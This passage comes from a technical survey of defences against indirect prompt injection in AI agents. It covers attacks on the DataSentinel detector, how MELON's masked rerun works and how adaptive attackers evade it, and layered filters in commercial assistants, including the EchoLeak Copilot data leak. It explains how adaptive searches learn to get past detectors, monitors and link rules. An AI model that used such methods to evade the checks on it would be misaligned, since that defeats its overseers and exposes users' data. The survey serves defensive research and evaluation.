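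Choudhary and colleagues' claim that DataSentinel's training made the detector worse is weaker than it looks. The trained detector missed 47% to 99% of their attacks, depending on the task, while the untrained Mistral-7B missed only 5% to 12%. But in the same experiment the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts. It caught the attacks by flagging nearly everything, as the first Prompt Guard did, which made it unusable. Liu and colleagues measured false positive rates of only 1% to 10% for the plain method, also with Mistral-7B, so the two teams must have set it up differently. DataSentinel's near-perfect record on clean text was a real improvement, even though the attack defeats it.

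### Repairs that Choudhary and colleagues considered

The paper discusses three possible repairs and rejects all of them, by argument and without experiments.

More adversarial training would add such attacks to the training data, but they can be worded in practically unlimited ways. The detector would also have to learn to obey injected instructions in general but not those that lead it to output the key, and these two aims conflict.

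The operator could also keep the wording of the detection instruction secret. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the request to repeat a key will always differ from the user's real request, because it has a fixed answer that doesn't depend on the text. They argue that an attacker can exploit this difference without knowing the exact wording. This seems plausible, but an attacker who didn't know the wording would probably need more attempts, and nobody measured how many.

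The third repair is to cut the untrusted text into pieces and test each separately, in the hope that one contains a plain injection that the detector will catch. The number of tests grows quickly with the length of the text if the operator tests every possible piece, and the attacker may not have included a plain injection.

They recommend dropping the requirement that the detector follow injected instructions, which would make it an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. They also suggest examining the detector's internal workings, such as which parts of the prompt most affect its output, instead of relying on the output alone.

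### Two more attacks on DataSentinel

In the 2025 test of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel on two of the seven tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The main model was told to do one, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. The attacker was a language model that could revise each attack over five rounds, and reinforcement learning improved it between sessions.

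The attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy for both tasks, about as well as it would have without any defence.

The published example works differently from Choudhary and colleagues' attack. It reads like guidance on how to carry out a classification, and changes what the task means without openly cancelling it. Such text is difficult for any detector that looks for a clash between two instructions. But sentiment analysis and spam detection are similar tasks, since both attach one of a few labels to a short message. Turning one into the other is a smaller step than getting an agent that is summarising an inbox to forward a file, so this result alone is weak evidence about agents.

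In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) attacked the detector with full access to its parameters but no knowledge of the key. Their unmodified injections never passed the detector. After automated optimisation, 96.5% of 3,600 injected texts passed, ranging from 90% to 100% across six injected tasks. They measured only whether the detector passed the text as clean, not whether a main model then followed the injected instructions.

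This result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' own automated attack, which had the same access and mostly failed. But their attack had to get past the detector and control the main model with the same text, and it used only 50 rounds of optimisation per text. Datta and colleagues' attack only had to get past the detector.

### DataSentinel on agents and unfamiliar text

Three groups have tested the detector on material unlike its original test set, and in each case it missed far more than 7% of ordinary attacks or let many of them succeed.

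The most relevant test for agents is in *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Three members of the team had also worked on DataSentinel. The team ran four static attacks in AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, and counted a scenario as compromised if any of the four succeeded.

| Defence | False positive rate (tool outputs) | False negative rate (tool outputs) | Utility under attack | ASR (scenarios) |
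|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Protect AI's detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

DataSentinel kept its main strength, a low false alarm rate. It flagged only one clean tool output in a thousand, far too few to interrupt many tasks. This suggests that Liu and colleagues' worry about harmless instructions matters less for AgentDojo's emails and web pages. But DataSentinel missed almost half of the injected outputs, even though none of the attackers had adapted to it. This may be because it was trained on short news items, which look very different from tool outputs.

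Utility under attack fell by 18 points, probably because DataSentinel blocks the whole text, including legitimate material, while PromptArmor deletes only the suspicious passage.

Datta and colleagues tested DataSentinel on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, code, web pages and similar documents. DataSentinel roughly halved the attack success rate, from 32.5% to 17.0% on questions about emails and from 83.0% to 46.0% on coding tasks.

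*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* tested the released detector on users' attempts to extract a system prompt, a task it was not trained for. The detector flagged only 38.3% of them. A polite request to see the system prompt need not override any instructions, so a detector that receives one alongside a key may well still repeat the key.

### What has replaced it

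Nobody seems to have published a repaired version of DataSentinel. The recent papers that discuss it mostly use it as a baseline for different approaches, which follow the two directions Choudhary and colleagues recommended.

One way to detect an injection is to ask a model directly whether the text contains one. Liu and colleagues had good reason to reject this method in early 2025, because Mistral-7B flagged nearly every clean text. Within months, Shi and colleagues showed that the result depended on the model and the prompt. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, adding a definition of prompt injection to the prompt cut the false negative rate from 60.2% to 15.7% but raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 11.2%. GPT-4.1 made almost no errors of either kind, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did nearly as well.

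PromptArmor needs no key, so it doesn't have the weakness in known-answer detection's design. An injection could still manipulate it, as with any language model used as a filter. When Shi and colleagues tested it with an automated attack that adapts to the defence, the attack succeeded in 0.3% of scenarios. But against an undefended agent, the same attack texts succeeded in only 37% of scenarios, compared with 70% for texts optimised against that agent. A stronger attack might therefore succeed against PromptArmor much more often.

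*BASIS* instead detects injections using signals from the main model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt contributes to the next word. On Qwen3-8B, where known-answer detection did no better than guessing, it separated clean and injected texts perfectly on all four tasks tested. The method needs the model's internal calculations, so operators who rent a commercial model through an API usually can't use it.

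Datta and colleagues' own defence, SONAR, uses a small classifier instead of a generative model. The classifier compares each sentence of the untrusted text with the user's request and with the neighbouring sentences, and SONAR removes the sentences that don't fit. On BIPIA, the attack success rate was between 0% and 2% on three of the four kinds of task and 15% on code, where SONAR also tended to delete useful material.

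## MELON, which runs the agent twice

MELON tests the agent's tool calls by running the agent a second time without the user's request, whereas DataSentinel tests a text before the agent acts on it. Zhu and colleagues presented MELON at ICML in July 2025. It needs no training and no access to the model's parameters.

The idea is that a hijacked agent has stopped working for the user. If an injected email makes the agent forward a file, the agent would probably forward it whatever the user had asked for. After a successful attack, with T for the user's task, A for the agent's actions and O for the tool outputs as before,

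P(Aₜ₊₁ | T, A₁…Aₜ, O₁…Oₜ) ≈ P(Aₜ₊₁ | O₁…Oₜ)

In an ordinary run, the probability on the left is much larger, because the agent would have little reason to take the action if nobody had asked for it. MELON removes the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same call, without estimating either probability.

### The masked run

At each step, the program does the following:

1. It joins all the tool outputs so far into one block of text and gives this to the agent's model with a neutral prompt. It leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
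2. It stores any tool calls that the model produces in a cache, without running them.
3. It lets the original run produce its next action.
4. It compares each tool call in that action with every call in the cache. If any two are similar enough, it ends the run before the call takes effect.

The neutral prompt presents the tool outputs as the contents of a file and asks the model to follow any instructions in the file, then summarize it. The masked run is therefore meant to follow injected instructions, much like DataSentinel's detector. If the file contains no instructions, the model only has to write a summary, which needs no tools. Deleting the user's request instead works less well, because the model may then treat the earlier tool outputs as examples to imitate and make up its own calls. Zhu and colleagues also include two worked examples in the prompt.

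MELON needs the cache because the two runs can reach the injected task at different times. The original run may finish the user's work first, while the masked run has no other work and starts the injected task immediately. Comparing only calls from the same step would miss the match.

MELON compares tool calls and ignores the model's replies, since the two runs usually produce different text even when they make the same call. The program writes each call as a short line with the tool's name and arguments. For an email it keeps only the recipients, and for a payment only the recipient and the amount. An embedding model then converts each line into a vector, a list of numbers, so that lines with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of an original call c and a cached call h is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

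sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

Here φ is the embedding model, and MELON raises an alarm if any similarity is above 0.8. Two calls that do the same thing with slightly different arguments therefore still match.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the masked run makes any tool call, but it would unnecessarily end the many original runs in which the injection fails.

### A clean task and an injected task

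Suppose the user asks the agent to read today's email and put tomorrow's meeting in the calendar. When there is no injection, the inbox tool returns five ordinary emails. The masked run summarises them and makes no tool calls, so the cache stays empty. The original run calls the calendar tool, and the call goes ahead because it matches nothing in the cache.

In the injected case, the fifth email contains an instruction for the reader's assistant to forward a file to an outside address. The similarity scores below are invented.

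| Step | Original run | Masked run | Highest similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the inbox | Has nothing to read yet | – | Continues |
| 2 | Adds the meeting to the calendar | Forwards the file | 0.35 | Continues |
| 3 | Forwards the file | Writes a summary | 0.98 | Alarm |

The match in step 3 is with the call the program cached in step 2. The meeting is in the calendar and the file stays where it is, but the alarm ends the run before the user gets a final reply.

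### Results on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues ran four static attacks on all 629 scenarios with three agent models. They also tested MELON-Aug, which adds Prompt Sandwiching (repeating the user's request after each tool output) to MELON. Each cell gives, in order, utility without an attack, utility under attack, and the attack success rate (ASR). The last two are averages over the four attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
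|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% / 69.1% / 16.06% | 57.7% / 46.5% / 15.78% | 74.9% / 54.7% / 28.50% |
| Repeating the request | 83.5% / 77.9% / 9.18% | 53.6% / 46.4% / 6.72% | 72.2% / 62.6% / 18.32% |
| MELON | 68.0% / 58.8% / 0.24% | 50.5% / 36.3% / 0.95% | 63.9% / 46.3% / 1.27% |
| MELON-Aug | 76.3% / 68.7% / 0.32% | 55.7% / 37.3% / 0.56% | 67.0% / 52.9% / 0.72% |

The GPT-4o average of 16.06% understates MELON's effect, because three of the four attacks hardly worked on that model even without a defence. The fourth succeeded in 51.03% of scenarios without a defence and in 0.95% (six scenarios) with MELON.

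Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 78 of the 97 user tasks on its own (80.41%) and 66 with MELON (68.04%), a loss of 12 tasks. MELON-Aug recovered eight of those 12 with almost the same attack success rate. Under attack, its completion rate was about ten percentage points higher than MELON's, probably because repeating the request keeps the agent on the user's task, so fewer injections divert it and MELON ends fewer runs.

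MELON's advantage over GPT-4o as an input filter is that the agent completed more user tasks under attack (58.8% against 20.8%). The filter kept the attack success rate nearly as low as MELON did.

Zhu and colleagues removed or changed MELON's parts one at a time and found that how it compares actions matters most. Against the strongest attack on GPT-4o, the ASR rose from 0.95% to 1.75% without the cache, and to 2.70% when they deleted the user's request instead of replacing it. It rose to 17.33% when they compared whole actions, including the text of the replies. When there was no attack, this last version completed 78% of the tasks, which suggests that it rarely raised any alarms.

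Changing the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference. The ASR stayed at about 1% and utility without an attack at 67% to 68%, probably because most pairs of calls in AgentDojo are either nearly identical or clearly different. The set-up instructions published with Zhu and colleagues' code use a threshold of 0.1, well outside the range they tested, without explaining why. If the threshold is defined the same way there, anyone who follows the instructions gets a much more sensitive detector than the one in the paper.

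The second run also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and so the cost of using a commercial model. It adds less delay, because the two runs can go in parallel. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, later found that MELON used 1.66 to 1.73 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on three other benchmarks.

### The nine false alarms

With GPT-4o, MELON raised a false alarm in nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. (The counts by suite in the paper's appendix add up to eight.) The agent completed 12 fewer tasks with MELON than without it, so false alarms can't explain the whole loss.

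Zhu and colleagues argue that none of the nine was really a mistake. In each case the user told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source without checking them. One user asked it to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, and another to pay a bill stored in a file. The neutral prompt also asks the model to follow instructions, so both runs made the same calls. An attacker who could edit the to-do list would control the agent.

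There is good evidence that such requests are risky. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a static attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let the content determine the action, and in 64% or less where the user named the action.

But the user did ask for the bill to be paid, even if the request was risky. Wang and colleagues offer a more useful test, which is whether the text exceeds its owner's authority. A company that sends a bill may set the amount and the account. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. By this test, an alarm on a genuine bill is a false alarm. MELON can't apply the test, because the masked run contains neither the user's request nor any information about who may decide what.

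Such requests make up about a tenth of AgentDojo's tasks, but they may be more common in practice, because people delegate to an agent partly to avoid reading the to-do list themselves. Asking the user to confirm the call would suit these cases better than ending the run.

### The 66 missed attacks

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 cases in which the strongest attack evaded detection on the three models:

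| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attack worked through the agent's reply, without a tool call | 48 (73%) |
| The original run reused information that the masked run fetched again, so the calls differed | 10 (15%) |
| The agent made up information instead of calling a tool to get it | 4 (6%) |
| The agent called a tool that doesn't exist | 4 (6%) |

MELON's results for this attack imply only about 22 full successes across the three models, so the 66 probably include attacks that evaded the check but did not reach their goal.

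The largest group arises because MELON compares only tool calls, so it misses injections that do their harm in the reply, such as one that gets the agent to recommend an expensive hotel. Other checks on tool calls have the same gap. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 51 static attacks that succeeded against their defence also worked entirely through the agent's message to the user. Zhu and colleagues tried adding the replies to MELON's comparison, but judging by the effect on the ASR, this did not solve the problem.

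The last two groups are accidents on the agent's part, and may become rarer as models improve.

### What the error bound proves

The proof in the published paper, *MELON: Provable Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in AI Agents*, applies to an extended version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. Each run i produces a similarity score dᵢ between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold θ, typically 0.5. θ is separate from the 0.8 threshold used to match two calls.

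Let μ_B be the expected score for a harmless action and μ_V the expected score for an action that an injection caused. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

as long as μ_B < θ < μ_V. Zhu and colleagues give an example with μ_B = 0.3, μ_V = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100. The margin is 0.2 on each side, so both bounds are

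exp(−2 × 100 × 0.2²) = exp(−8) ≈ 0.00034

The paper prints 0.00018, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic. It doesn't affect the argument. The number of runs matters more:

| Masked runs | Bound on each error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 58 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.034% |

The AgentDojo results all come from a single masked run, for which the 92% bound is almost uninformative. An operator who wanted the 0.034% bound would need about a hundred times as many model calls as an undefended agent makes.

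The bound also depends on two assumptions, and an attacker has influence over both.

One is that the scores are independent. All 100 runs use the same model and read the same text, so whatever causes an error in one run may well cause it in the others. If all the runs always agreed, the true error rate would be that of a single run.

An operator could get around this by drawing the neutral prompts at random, which would make the scores independent for any given text. But μ_V would then have to be the expected score for that particular text, and the second assumption fails because the attacker writes the text. The proof doesn't show that μ_V is above the threshold. The figure of 0.7 is an example, and the high detection rates on AgentDojo come from static attacks whose texts were written without MELON in mind.

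Suppose an attacker finds a text that hijacks the original run but has an expected score of only 0.3 in the masked runs. By the same inequality, the chance that the average over 100 runs exceeds 0.5 is at most 0.034%, so the system would almost always miss this attack. Adding more runs would make a miss even more likely.

The harmless to-do list has the opposite problem. If nearly every masked run follows the list, the expected score is above the threshold, so extra runs make a false alarm more likely.

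So the proof is valid, but it covers a defender who already knows that injected and harmless actions get different scores on average. Experiments would have to test whether that difference holds when an attacker tries to change the scores.

### The adaptive re-test

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with the automated search from their test of twelve defences. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of the 80 scenarios even though it had no information about MELON. It happened to find texts that caused the harmful tool call in the original run but not in the masked one. When the team gave the search full knowledge of the paper and the code, it quickly learned to look for texts that have different effects in the two runs, and it succeeded in 95% of the scenarios.

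The table gives each result without MELON, then with it. The 95% for Llama comes from the informed search, so the other three adaptive figures presumably do too.

| Agent model | Utility | Static ASR (scenarios) | Adaptive ASR (scenarios) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% / 58% | 30% / 0% | 100% / 89% | 13 / 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% / 66% | 0% / 0% | 75% / 71% | 58 / 110 |
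| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% / 58% | 35% / 23% | 100% / 95% | 14 / 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 73% / 60% | 5% / 0% | 96% / 84% | 37 / 77 |

On three of the four models, MELON performed against the static attack as its designers had reported. The exception was Llama, with a static ASR of 23%, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured 0.8% on the same model with the same type of attack. But the attack also succeeded less often against their undefended agent, in 6% of scenarios compared with 35% here, so the two set-ups must have differed in more than the choice of scenarios.

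MELON lowered the adaptive ASR by 4 to 12 percentage points. It also roughly doubled the median number of queries on GPT-5 Mini and MetaSecAlign, the two models that were already harder to attack. That gives some protection against an attacker limited to a few queries, though the medians leave out scenarios where the search failed. The re-test covered only plain MELON, not MELON-Aug, so it doesn't show whether repeating the user's request would have helped.

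Ma, Li and colleagues object that many of the attacks in the 2025 test involved a human, which makes them hard to reproduce. The objection is weaker here because an automated search produced these figures.

### The human contest

People had a harder time than the search. The contest used one office scenario for MELON, with six model settings. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded, and the change in percentage points:

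| Agent model | Without MELON | With MELON | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% | −10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 0.0% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 5.0% | 2.1% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 0.3% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.3% | 1.1% | −1.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 1.9% | 2.4% | +0.5 |

The rate fell on five of the six, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, and rose slightly on GPT-5 with low reasoning. MELON did much better than the filters, against which the success rate of attacks per submission often rose. Differences in effort and repeated entries may have affected these results too, and the single scenario may happen to suit MELON, but differences in who took part are unlikely to explain a 28-fold drop.

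As with Prompt Sandwiching, a defence can have a low attack success rate per submission and still have a high ASR per scenario. At a success rate of 11.1% per submission, an attacker would need about 26 independent submissions for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 0.4%, the attacker would need about 750. Participants found 69 successful injections against MELON. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and, unlike most of the participants, learned systematically from each one.

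### A published secret

Nasr and colleagues class MELON as a secret-knowledge defence because they think it implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the neutral prompt. This seems odd at first, because Zhu and colleagues printed the full prompt in their appendix and released the code.

The classification makes more sense for a deployed system than for the paper, because an operator doesn't have to use the published prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried a paraphrase of it and three other tasks (judging sentiment, checking grammar and translating), and the ASR for the strongest attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. The operator could therefore change the prompt every day with little effort, as one might change a key, and someone who had read the paper would not know the current one.

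Hiding the neutral prompt's wording may not help much. The successful attacks exploit a difference between the two runs, and any neutral prompt creates one because it is not the user's request. To hide that difference, an operator would have to conceal that the agent runs twice.

The two Llama results give a rough estimate of how much of MELON's protection depends on secrecy. The search succeeded in every scenario without MELON, in 95% when the attacker knew everything about the defence, and in 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it. Secrecy thus accounted for 19 of the 24 percentage points by which MELON reduced the ASR. Nobody has published the same comparison for an operator who keeps the method public and changes only the prompt.

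### Later tests on harder tasks

Two groups tested MELON in 2026 on more demanding benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used tasks from a set of everyday phone-style apps (AppWorld), from customer service (VitaBench) and from a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench). The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. An attacking model could revise each text up to 12 times, and could receive a description of the defence. Each cell gives utility without an attack, then ASR per attack:

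| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% / 50.0% | 96.0% / 45.9% | 82.2% / 44.4% |
| MELON | 65.1% / 35.4% | 88.5% / 25.9% | 66.7% / 26.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.6% / 20.8% | 88.8% / 24.7% | 68.9% / 22.2% |

Repeating the user's request did better than MELON on both measures in all three benchmarks, and it used 9% to 22% more tokens, compared with about 70% more for MELON. The difference in ASR is only one or two attacks on VitaBench and Terminal-Bench, but it is substantial on AppWorld. This is surprising because Prompt Sandwiching achieved so little against the much longer search in the 2025 test.

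The scoring may have been unfair to MELON. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call never runs, but MELON blocks calls only after the agent has requested them. If they counted any of these blocked requests, MELON's true attack success rate was lower than reported.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which MELON protected the agent well but left it able to do very little useful work. They used AgentDyn, where the agent should follow some third-party instructions. Even without an attack, MELON reduced utility to between single digits and the mid-teens in percentage terms on every model. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks. This fits the nine false alarms on AgentDojo, since a masked run will often follow a helpful instruction too.

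The ASR stayed low even when an automated attacker adapted its texts. On Qwen3-235B, a large open model, it rose from 2.6% to 4.6%. That attacker was far weaker than the one in the 2025 test because it had no information about which defence was in use, had only six rounds per injection target, and needed a single text that worked across several user requests. The agent also had fewer chances to go wrong because it completed so few tasks.

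The same researchers tried attacks that spread the harmful goal over several steps, so that no single tool output looks suspicious. These succeeded in 29% to 71% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.4% with MELON. MELON's design may help because its masked run reads all the tool outputs together. But the agent completed only 14% to 27% of the user tasks under attack.

MELON is even less suited to tasks without tools. *MINE* (2026) tests defences on questions about a document, and MELON kept the attack success rate low there only by discarding the document. Its accuracy under an adaptive attack was 9.8% on one set of questions and 0.9% on a version with longer documents.

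## Filters in deployed assistants

Most of the results so far come from research prototypes in which one check protects one model. Commercial assistants combine several checks, and their makers publish few details, so outsiders can judge these products only from flaws that security researchers disclose and from the companies' own tests. One of the best-documented flaws was found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has explained how the layers around its assistants are meant to work together.

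### Microsoft's classifier and fixed rules

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make attacks less likely to succeed but will sometimes miss one, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed, whatever the language model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but considers detecting injections deterministically an open research problem.

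Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, is a probabilistic classifier. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. Other developers can use it by sending text to a Microsoft cloud service. If the classifier flags the text, the developer's program has to block it or respond in some other way. The alert can also appear in the customer's security software, where staff can compare it with other signs of an attack.

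Microsoft's post gives no detection rate, false positive rate or delay for Prompt Shields. The classifier was trained on known attacks, so it probably shares the main weakness of the four filters in the 2025 test, which often let through injections that read like office notices. Updates help against a new technique only after somebody has found and reported it.

Microsoft also developed Spotlighting, the prompting defence that marks untrusted text. Its three forms are putting random delimiters around the text, inserting a special character between all the words, and converting the whole text into a standard encoding that the model can still read. Microsoft counts Spotlighting as probabilistic too, which fits the mixed results Nasr and colleagues got with it.

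The deterministic rules apply mainly to what leaves the system. As with the links that OpenAI checks, a web address in the assistant's reply can carry private data to an outsider. A link sends the data only if the user clicks it, but the browser loads images automatically. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw involving images, Microsoft blocked that route with a fixed rule and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Like the exact-match filters described earlier, these rules don't require a model to judge whether text is malicious.

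Blocking images and links doesn't prevent all data leaks, because an agent with tools can send data out directly, for instance by writing to a public code repository. Even calling a tool can reveal one bit of information to an outsider who can observe the call.

Microsoft therefore also limits what an assistant can access and do. By default, an assistant following an injected instruction can use all of the user's permissions. Administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such confirmations make a product less convenient.

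The aim is to keep a successful injection from doing serious damage. Microsoft compares this with memory protections in ordinary software, which make it harder to turn a programming error into a break-in. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot. An outsider could obtain data from Copilot's context, the material it was processing, by sending an employee a single email. The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

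The researchers said an attacker could extract any data in that context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They also described EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives EchoLeak's severity score as 9.3 out of 10, which is critical.

The attack got past several layers in sequence. According to *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, these included Copilot's classifier for injections in outside content, which does the same job as Prompt Shields, and link redaction, which removes links from replies.

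Microsoft promises only to make attacks less likely, so it is unsurprising that a classifier would miss one. The failure of link redaction is more informative because it shows that a fixed rule guarantees its result only for the cases its developers wrote it to recognise. Exact-match filters failed on altered secrets for the same reason.

The combination also offered less protection than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest. Suppose a classifier misses one injection in ten and a link rule misses one dangerous link in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. This calculation works for attacks chosen without regard to the product, but not for an attacker who studies the product and looks for a single message that gets past every layer.

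Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Customers did not have to install anything. The flaw became public on June 11, when Aim Labs published its report and Microsoft published its advisory.

No customer is known to have been harmed. The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft for this because it controls the service. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, since it required nothing unusual of them.

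Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar leaks in about a dozen products. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An office assistant can hardly do without the first two, because people want it to read company files and incoming email. This helps to explain why Microsoft applied its fixed rules to the third.

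### The leaks of August 2026

Two more leaks became public within a week in August 2026. In one, a hidden input made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which summarises Ars Technica's reporting.

The other flaw affected Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, showed that a web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an outside address. The company had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the reports appeared.

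The new Copilot leak came about fifteen months after the fix for EchoLeak, and it shows that this type of attack was still possible in the version attacked. Nobody knows how many other attempts failed, so the leak can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, or whether Copilot had become safer or less safe in the meantime.

Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem, because a popular product attracts more researchers and a company that encourages reports will receive more of them. The count also depends on how a company defines a flaw. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend, so an injection that only changes the wording of a summary might never appear in a public list.

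Incidents have an advantage over most laboratory tests because they involve the whole product. EchoLeak had to get past the model, the classifier and the link rule as Microsoft had configured them. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed the gap in the link rule.

### Public challenges

Unlike an incident, a public challenge shows how many attacks were attempted. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, more than 800 people tried to beat a set of injection defences. Microsoft published over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers to use.

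Willison describes a smaller challenge in 2026. Its organiser gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 access to a file of secrets and let the public send it emails. The agent's prompt contained rules against revealing credentials, running commands or sending data out in response to an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. The organiser had spent $500 on the model, and Google had suspended the agent's account because it received so many emails.

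If all 6,000 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, this result would mean that the success rate was probably no higher than 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But many of the emails were probably weak or repetitive, and the challenge covered only one agent with one secret. Willison takes the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

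### Anthropic's tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6 are much less reassuring for another type of agent. They come from the model's system card, a document describing the company's tests of the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published the card on February 5, 2026, and broke down attack success rates by type of agent, number of attempts and whether its safeguards were on.

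SuperAlign, a website on AI security, lists some of the results. The attacks came from Shade, an automated system that adapts them to the target.

| Agent | Attempts allowed | ASR, safeguards off | ASR, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Writes code with a restricted set of tools | 200 | 0% | 0% |

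Safeguards doubled the share of attacks that still failed after 200 attempts, from 21.4% to 42.9%. But an attacker with 200 attempts against the protected agent succeeded about three times as often as one with a single attempt against the unprotected agent.

Some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others, as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 79% success rate after eight attempts. Yet about a fifth of the targets withstood all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

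This makes the email challenge easier to reconcile with the system card. A single email agent could resist thousands of attempts even if most screen-operating agents on the same model did not.

Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers and monitors, so the difference of 21.5 percentage points is their combined effect. It is still the clearest company figure for how much protection checks outside the model add under adaptive attack. The coding agent's results can't show this effect, since no attack succeeded even without the safeguards.

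Later training seems to have made a larger difference than the safeguards did. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of results for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, covers a 19-scenario benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview and about 18% against Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero after 100 attempts. These results compare models, so they don't measure how well a filter works.

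### What OpenAI's 97.13% counts

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol to most paying ChatGPT customers and GPT-6 Luna to free accounts. Bao (鲍) reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% on indirect prompt injection. The figures come from OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published the same day.

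The attacker in this test was GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to find injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the scoring for an earlier model. GPT-Red controls a single message in each test environment, such as the content that a tool returns. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defending model:

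ASR = successful attacks / queries to the defender

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model of that generation, reports the same thing from the defender's side, as an average success rate per query. Assuming that OpenAI kept this definition in October, 97.13% means that GPT-Red succeeded in 2.87% of its queries, or about one in 35.

| Model | Defender's success per query | Attacker's success per query |
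|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% |

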